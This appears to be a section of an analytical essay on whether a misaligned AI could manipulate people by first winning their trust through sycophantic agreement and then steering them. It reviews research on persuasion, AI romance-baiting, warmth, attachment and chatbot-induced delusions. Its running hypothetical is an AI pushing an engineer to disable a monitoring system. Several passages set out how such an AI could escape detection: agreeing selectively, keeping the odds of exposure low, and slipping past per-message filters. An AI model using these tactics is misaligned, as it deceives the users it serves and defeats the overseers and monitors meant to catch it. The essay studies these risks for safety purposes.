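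Part of the difference would appear even if suspicion worked perfectly against both persuasion and flattery. A person who decides to ignore a chatbot goes back to what they thought before, which defeats a chatbot that was trying to change their mind but leaves in place any belief it was agreeing with. Someone who learns that a chatbot flatters everyone has a reason to disregard its verdict on her quarrel with her sister, but she still hasn't heard her sister's side. So labels may fail against flattery because there is little for suspicion to undo, even if flattery is no more powerful an influence than persuasion.

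Much less evidence supports the other half of the argument, that steering arouses suspicion without outside help. Vigilance should be strongest when a message contradicts someone's beliefs, but *The AI's Poker Face* reviews earlier research with mixed results on this. In one study, chatbots whose values differed from the user's sometimes pushed people in the opposite direction. In another, people were more vulnerable to deceptive rhetoric when it contradicted their beliefs.

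Some of the people in the DISARM experiment who saw no warnings probably became suspicious on their own. The group's average shift of 15.3 points already includes the effect of any such suspicion.

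## Whether a manipulator can hide behind agreement

The main reply to the resistance argument is that a manipulator can agree with someone for weeks to earn their trust, and only then start to steer them. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) compares chatbots to skilled salespeople, who win trust by listening and adapting to the customer, whether or not the product is in the customer's interest. If this kind of trust lasts, people may not resist once the steering starts.

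How well the strategy works depends on what the manipulator wants. Take again the AI that wants a network engineer to switch off a monitoring system. If she already thinks the system is a waste of time, the AI can keep agreeing with her. If she thinks the system is important, the AI must at some point contradict her, and it may then lose the trust it earned by agreeing.

### When the user already leans the right way

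Agreement increases trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers gave the model a position at random, so it agreed with some people and disagreed with others. People rated it as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no such effect. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people had more trust in both the ability and the integrity of the sycophantic model.

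An AI whose goal matches what the engineer already wants can rely on this trust without risking it. A transcript of their conversation would look like one from a sycophantic chatbot with no goal.

But if an AI always replies exactly as a sycophant would, it has no more influence than the minimum in the lower-bound argument. To have more, it must treat some opinions differently, for instance by agreeing more readily with complaints about monitoring systems than with other complaints. The engineer can't notice this, because she sees only her own conversation.

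The AI's developer could detect selective agreement by comparing how often the AI agrees with users on different subjects. Suppose the AI endorses 80% of complaints about monitoring systems and 70% of complaints about other software. Comparing about 290 conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A company with millions of conversations has more than enough data, but it would have to think of comparing those two subjects. If it searched thousands of subjects, chance alone would produce many false alarms.

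Agreement also may not be enough to make someone act. The engineer can be certain that the system is useless and still leave it on because she doesn't want to lose her job. The AI then has to push her to turn it off, even though they agree about the system.

### When the manipulator has to push

A user who trusts a chatbot enough can go on trusting it after it gives suspicious advice. Suppose the engineer values the system and is 90% sure that her chatbot is an honest adviser. The chatbot then recommends switching the system off, which she thinks a manipulator would be 20 times as likely to do as an honest adviser. By Bayes' rule, she should now be only 31% sure that it is honest. If weeks of pleasant agreement had first made her 99% sure, she should still be 83% sure after the same recommendation, and she might well follow it.

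She would be wrong to let the agreement raise her confidence so far. A manipulator would have agreed with her too, so agreement is little evidence of honesty. If she understood this, her confidence would still be about 90% when the recommendation came, and the AI would have wasted its weeks of agreeing with her. The strategy relies on people treating agreement as a sign of good character, and the ratings that Eder and colleagues collected suggest that many do.

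A direct test would have an AI make the same unwelcome request of two groups, one immediately and the other after a week of agreeing with them. The best-known experiment on the subject instead compared an AI with a human. It appears in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court people online for weeks before pressing them to put money into fake investments. For seven days, 22 people texted two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners spent the week building a platonic friendship, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

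The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about 10 people) to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18% (about 4). Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. Some briefly suspected it was an AI, and one asked outright but believed its denial. This is what one would expect if trust makes people discount warning signs.

The experiment shows that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week and then get some people to do a small favour, but not that the friendship was the reason they did it. Both the AI and the human partners spent the week building trust, so there was no group that received the request without it. The comparison between AI and human is also shaky. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. They recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which people may have found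 more useful. With so few participants, an exact test would find the difference in installs significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

Building trust also costs the manipulator some of its targets. It pays only if

k · s_late > s_now

where k is the share of people still talking when the request comes, s_late is the share of those people who then comply, and s_now is the share who would have complied at the start. In this experiment, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. Counting everyone who enrolled, about 31% installed the AI's app. If more than 31% would have installed it on the first day, the week of friendship was a waste.

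The fraud itself is better evidence that trust can survive a harmful request, since victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, the criminals soon drop people who seem sceptical or poor, so their results are weak evidence of how an average person would respond. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, but the gangs still left the final demand for money to experienced humans. Insiders said that stage needed improvisation and quick responses to resistance, so even weeks of building trust evidently don't make it easy to get the money.

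### Warmth, attachment and simultaneous agreement

Friendliness can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. A plain version of the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100 more than a warm version that used praise and emojis. Relating the arguments to the person's job or hobbies weakened them by a similar amount, but an assistant that was both warm and personalized was about as persuasive as the plain one.

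The assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Whichever version they talked to, between 54 and 60% of those who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. No group reconsidered alone, so it isn't clear how many would have switched anyway, but the difference between the two directions suggests that the assistant had a large effect. It did this without first agreeing with anyone, but nobody had a stake in the question.

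The assistant's warmth was superficial, so the experiment can't show what weeks of agreement would do. Warmth and agreement often go together in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models for warmth also made them more sycophantic.

A manipulator can also agree and push at the same time. In the voice experiment in *The AI's Poker Face*, GPT-4o talked to people in the UK about feminism for around ten minutes. When told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people about 1 point in that direction on an 11-point scale, and people who had disagreed at the start moved further. When told to maintain that feminism had gone too far, it moved people about 0.4 points the other way. The researchers didn't control how sycophantic GPT-4o was, but another model that checked the transcripts found sycophancy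 in about 87% of the conversations in which it took a side.

The sycophancy was not associated with any change in people's opinions, but this evidence is weak because few conversations lacked sycophancy. The analysis also seems to have tested for movement in only one direction along the scale, so if sycophancy helped both versions to persuade, the effects could have cancelled out. The experiment does show that a chatbot can validate people while arguing for its position, and that people who disagree with it can still move toward that position while it flatters them.

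Over longer periods, users may put up with pressure or odd requests from a chatbot because they don't want to lose it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which people became more attached to AI that sought a relationship with them. Their distress at the thought of separation rose by about 2 percentage points a week on average, and it rose faster the more the AI sought a relationship. Attachment peaked at moderate levels of this behaviour. Users who are attached to a chatbot won't necessarily obey it, though.

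### Turning delusions against chosen people

A manipulator might try to use a delusional spiral instead of ordinary trust. *Manipulating Minds*, from the American think tank RAND, examines whether a hostile state or a badly misaligned AI could exploit AI psychosis. The researchers expect accidental cases to remain limited in scale and not to be concentrated among people who matter to national security. They are more worried about deliberate attempts on particular people or small groups. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* gives one of their hypothetical examples, in which the target comes to believe that a chatbot is sentient and must be listened to.

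That example avoids one of the main difficulties with using delusions to steer people. Convincing someone of a false theory of mathematics doesn't help a manipulator get a monitoring system switched off, but a person who feels bound to listen to a chatbot might accept new instructions from it. Some users already believe their chatbots are sentient, as the Spiralist personas show. A manipulator would also need them to believe they must do whatever the chatbot asks, and few of them seem to believe that.

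According to Kiplinger, RAND also found that beliefs are hard to turn into actions and that many people are probably not susceptible. The more common results of AI-related delusions, such as stopping medication and withdrawing from other people, wouldn't help most manipulators. All of this rests on a few dozen documented cases and on imagined scenarios. RAND calls the case evidence sparse and uneven, so its conclusions about deliberate use are informed guesses.

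Deluded people who do something drastic often seem to be pursuing their own aims. In HSToday, the physician Matthew Turner describes a 19-year-old who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. The exchange shows a chatbot encouraging a plan that the user had announced, but it is much weaker evidence that a chatbot could have given him a different plan.

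Deluded people also attract attention. Allan Brooks sent warnings to security agencies, and the man in Østergaard's case report wrote to politicians and was in hospital within months. An official who behaved like this would probably lose the access that made them worth targeting.

### Relatives and records

Families often notice as well. In April 2025, a Reddit user described a partner who claimed, after using ChatGPT, to have "the answers to the universe". The thread drew more than 1,500 replies, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, many from people who had seen something similar in a friend or relative. But relatives who notice a delusion can't always end it. They are also less likely to notice a small change, and they wouldn't think the engineer was ill if she merely came to believe that her monitoring system was pointless.

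Chat logs can reveal what relatives miss. Psychiatrists treating the woman who believed she was talking to her dead brother could read what ChatGPT had told her. It had warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but UCSF reports that it had also said "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". A manipulator that works through a commercial chatbot leaves the same kind of record with each attempt.

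This matters most to a manipulator that needs many attempts. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds and d the chance that it exposes the manipulator. If both are small and the attempts come one after another, the chance of succeeding before being exposed is about

s / (s + d)

If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds and 1 in 100 leads to exposure, the manipulator has about a 9% chance of succeeding before it is exposed. Doubling its success rate would raise this only to about 17%, but hiding well enough that only 1 attempt in 10,000 exposed it would raise it to 91%. An AI with a low success rate therefore has a strong reason to stay close to ordinary agreement. A popular chatbot could also try thousands of people at once, before anyone had read a transcript.

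A person or program also has to recognise the manipulation in the record. Gressel and colleagues tested content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, which covered first contact and trust-building but not the demand for money. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of conversations in a similar set about tax scams, but none of the three filters correctly identified a single romance-baiting conversation, and every message they flagged was innocent. The filters judged messages one at a time, and each message was friendly. The researchers recommend analysing how a whole conversation develops, such as when rapid intimacy leads to talk of money. That could expose an AI that agrees first and pushes later, but not one that manipulates through agreement alone.
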